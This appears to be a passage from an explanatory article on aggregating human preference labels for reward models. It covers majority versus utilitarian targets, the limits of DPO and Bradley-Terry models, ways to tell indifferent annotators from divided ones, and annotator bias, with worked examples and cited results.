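### Counting people or weighing their preferences

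A developer might reply that B should win, because 40 people would gain a lot from it and 60 would lose only a little. This is the utilitarian view, which ranks responses by their average benefit to everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a standard goal but shows that it isn't always possible to tell from people's choices alone which response meets it.

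The average leaning can favour one response while most choices favour the other, because the probability of choosing a response levels off as preferences grow stronger. Suppose each person picks A with a probability equal to the sigmoid of how strongly they lean towards it. If everyone leans towards A by 0.41, the share for A is 0.60. If 65% lean towards A by 2.47 and 35% lean towards B by 6, the share is also 0.60, but the average leaning favours B by about 0.49.

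Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce the average value people get from responses. Suppose people value responses between 0 and 1, and someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Then, for some populations, any method given only one choice per person achieves no more than about 40% of the best possible average. Typical losses could be much smaller than in this worst case.

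An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, involves three equally common types of user, who value summaries as follows:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. But two of the three types prefer it to the short summary, and two prefer it to the long one, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) favours it. If choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, its lead is only about 50.3% to 49.7%.

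The strength of a preference also matters when one person compares improvements on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate health information over dangerous advice. The shares are the same, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same reward. Training does improve some prompts at the expense of others. In one of their DPO runs, loss rose on 27% of validation prompts.

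Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response, and collected over 25,000 judgments. In a small test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In full training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, though the payment method did worse on style.

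These results support weighing one prompt against another, but they don't settle whether 40 people should outvote 60. Whitfill and Slocum say they want to satisfy a single preference, the developer's. They combine labellers by dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which gives everyone's preferences the same spread. A person who cares deeply about most responses then counts no more than one who barely cares.

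Graded labels make comparisons between people even harder, since nobody knows whether one annotator's "clearly better" is worth two of another's "slightly better". They also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. In the 60/40 example, A's supporters could raise the average label from 0.45 to 0.60 by all answering "better". *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that annotators can gain from misreporting even with ordinary choices when there are more than two responses to rank. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalises strategyproofness, which means that no labeller gains by misreporting. For a single pair of responses, a forced choice is strategyproof but a graded label isn't. If both sides exaggerate as far as the form allows, the average label equals the share of people who prefer A.

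Responses can also be ranked by the product of people's benefits, instead of by the average benefit or the share who prefer each response. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product is higher for the response worth 2 to everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on the grounds that only averages, weighted or not, rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data.

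The utilitarian case for B is strong if the 40 would gain more than the 60 would lose. A five-label form is poor evidence of that, because the developer decides how much each label counts relative to the others. The share who prefer a response is a safer target for such labels, and a developer who cares about strength of preference should measure it separately. The choice may matter less for comparing whole models. *Command A* (2025) reports that using all five levels instead of plain wins, losses and ties didn't change its model rankings.

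### Indifference and division both give 0.5

An average label of 0.5 can mean that everyone answered "same", or that half answered "better" and half "worse". The fractional-label loss pushes the reward difference to zero in both cases. The distinction matters to the developer because either response will do if everyone is indifferent, but a divided population may need different responses for different users.

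The label counts distinguish these two populations, but forced choices don't. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, also consider people who waver, giving a definite answer each time but not always the same one. All three populations below produce a share of 0.5:

| Population | Answers if "same" is allowed | Two people disagree when forced to choose | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice |
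|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | all "same" | 50% | 50% |
| Wavering | half "better", half "worse" | 50% | 50% |
| Lastingly divided | half "better", half "worse" | 50% | 0% |

A "same" option identifies the indifferent population, and repeated judgments identify the divided one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both to tell all three populations apart. In general, the lasting part of the disagreement is twice the gap between the last two columns, which is 1 for the divided population and 0 for the others. For the running pair, two people disagree 32% of the time, so the lasting part is 0.64 if nobody ever changes their mind.

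The proof assumes that indifferent people are equally likely to pick either response, and that a person's repeated answers are independent given their settled views. Someone who remembers their first answer would look more settled than they are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduces this problem by hiding people's earlier choices when they judge a pair again. But its repeat judgments can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair, because only one person judged each pair.

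### How often annotators divide

In real preference data, annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues counted such pairs as diverging, except where no annotator expressed more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

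The HelpSteer2 preferences were inferred from the two responses' helpfulness ratings, so the kappa differs from the 0.489 for direct comparisons. A one-point gap between the ratings counted as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a significant one.

They then labelled the causes of disagreement in small samples of diverging pairs. One pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
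|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| One refusal, one answer | 5% | 4% |

More careful annotation won't remove most of these causes. Competent annotators can disagree even about an error if some consider it serious and others don't.

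Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separate the scores of two responses about as widely when annotators are divided as when they agree. Majority voting partly explains this, since a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one become the same training label. Training on every individual label preserves the difference between those votes, but the researchers report that a Bradley-Terry model trained this way still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. It did become less confident. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average probability it gave the response it scored higher was 0.67, down from 0.79 with majority labels.

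Language models used as judges have the same problem. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge may therefore lose the evidence that people disagree before training begins.

### Reward models that keep a distribution

Even a perfect estimate of p can't separate indifference from division, because both give 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward and a variance. The reward of a randomly drawn person follows a normal distribution, and so does the difference between their rewards for two responses, with

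mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. During training, the researchers set ρ from the share of annotators who call the pair a tie. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference for A, and a larger difference means a significant preference for A. The same thresholds with negative signs apply to B.

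This is a threshold model in which the standard deviation of the noise can vary from pair to pair. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of people call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 4, only 10% do, and 35% significantly prefer each response. The ordinary threshold model can't describe both populations because it uses the same standard deviation for all pairs.

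But a normal distribution is symmetric, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher mean reward. The model therefore can't represent the 60/40 example, where the majority prefers one response but the average strength favours the other.

Their classification model instead predicts how many annotators would give a response each helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. Its divisiveness score is the predicted probability of a 1 times that of a 5. The table compares the models on accuracy and on detecting significantly divided pairs. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair from the rest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

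| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model detects divided preferences better without losing accuracy, though its detection score of 0.615 is still far from reliable. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier version, which ignores ties and strength, reached only 53.3% accuracy on MultiPref, with a detection score of 0.549. Graded labels are therefore useful here even if their average doesn't equal p, because they carry information about the spread.

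The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. If a(i) is the probability that A gets rating i, and b(j) the probability that B gets rating j, the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = Σᵢ a(i) × Σ_(j<i) b(j)

The formula multiplies the probability of each rating A might get by the chance that B gets a lower one. Equal ratings count for neither side, so a developer who wants p as defined here has to add half the probability of a tie.

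The formula also assumes that the two ratings are independent, which is unrealistic when the same person gives both. Suppose 60 people rate A 6 and B 5, while 40 rate A 3 and B 7. The share who prefer A is 0.60. In the formula, A wins only when A is rated 6 and B is rated 5, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The model would therefore predict that B wins, even if it had both rating distributions exactly right. When the model needs a single score, it uses the average rating, which is 4.8 for A and 5.8 for B. B wins again because the minority's preferences are stronger.

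Training on comparisons doesn't determine the spread of the ratings either. For the running pair, the model fits p = 0.8 if it always rates A a 5, and rates B a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 6 otherwise. It fits equally well if it always rates B a 5, and rates A a 9 with probability 0.8 and a 1 otherwise, although this second pattern suggests that A is far more divisive.

The model ranks responses well. When the researchers replaced its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter language model, benchmark scores fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. They suggest that a distribution with several peaks could capture disagreement among annotators. Their calibration test checks only whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy at sorting responses into bad, normal and good.

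### Habits, order and the choice of annotators

The labels in the 60/40 example could also come from people who all feel equally strongly, if A's supporters choose cautious labels and B's choose emphatic ones. Such habits vary widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied expert judgments of aesthetic quality, individual annotators' share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%, and their tie rates in pairwise comparisons ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Instructions also influence these habits. The guidelines for the *Aya Model* (2024) told annotators to use ties only if they really couldn't decide.

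Removing a few careless annotators probably won't fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators varied in how inconsistent they were on a set of harm judgments, with no clear divide between good and bad annotators.

Showing the responses in random order, as *Command A*'s developers did, removes most but not all of the advantage of appearing first. Suppose appearing first adds 0.5 to a response's lead. People then prefer the first response of the running pair 86.8% of the time when they see it first and 70.8% when they see it second. The average is 78.8% instead of 80%, because the sigmoid flattens as the lead grows.

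A larger error can come from the choice of annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Few of them want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and that 10% of this group and 90% of the rest want the information. Then 26% of customers want it, compared with 50% of a population divided equally between the two groups.

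Graded labels can't correct this, because the problem would remain even if they matched the customers' 26% perfectly. If the company recorded each customer's income group, it could weight the answers to match the population it wants to serve. Weighting would still not account for strength of preference, including how much more the low-income students stand to lose.

### A direct test

Comparing one group's graded labels with another group's forced choices, as outlined earlier, would directly test the unbiasedness condition. To rule out other explanations, the researchers would randomly assign people to the two forms and show the responses in random order on both.

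If 100 people judge each pair in each form, and the graded labels again have a variance of 0.11, the standard error of the difference between the average label and the share is about 0.05 in the running example. That is too large to detect a bias of 0.03 in one pair. Averaging over 40 similar pairs, each judged by different people, reduces the standard error to about 0.008, so the same bias would be clear. Three groups of 40 pairs would need 24,000 judgments, fewer than the 40,000 in MultiPref.

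Whether the average label matches the share of people who prefer a response can depend on which pairs are compared. Suppose the responses in one group of pairs differ only by a spelling mistake, those in another differ by an obvious and dangerous factual error, and 98% of people choose the better response in both groups. Under the unbiasedness condition, the average label should be 0.98 in both. The voting model and the ordinary threshold model also predict equal averages, because both make the labels depend only on the reward difference. But if people report how strongly they feel, and everyone in the spelling group calls the response they prefer "slightly better" (0.75), the average there is only 0.74. The average would be higher in the other group, so no single formula could convert the average label into the right probability for both.

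The remaining group could contain divisive pairs, such as a refusal paired with an answer. Some participants would judge these pairs again a few days later, to help separate lasting disagreement between people from individuals changing their minds. A third form could include the instruction Liu and colleagues propose, that "slightly better" means 75% of people prefer the response. If the average label matched the share only on that form, the instruction's wording would be responsible for the match.

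No published study seems to have compared the average label with the share of people who prefer a response. The closest is Du's *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), in which five annotators used a binary form and another five used a five-point scale to label the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Agreement averaged 0.67 on the binary form and 0.72 on the five-point one, but Du doesn't make the comparison. Even if the individual labels were available, five people per form would be too few to separate the effect of the form from the habits of the people who used it.
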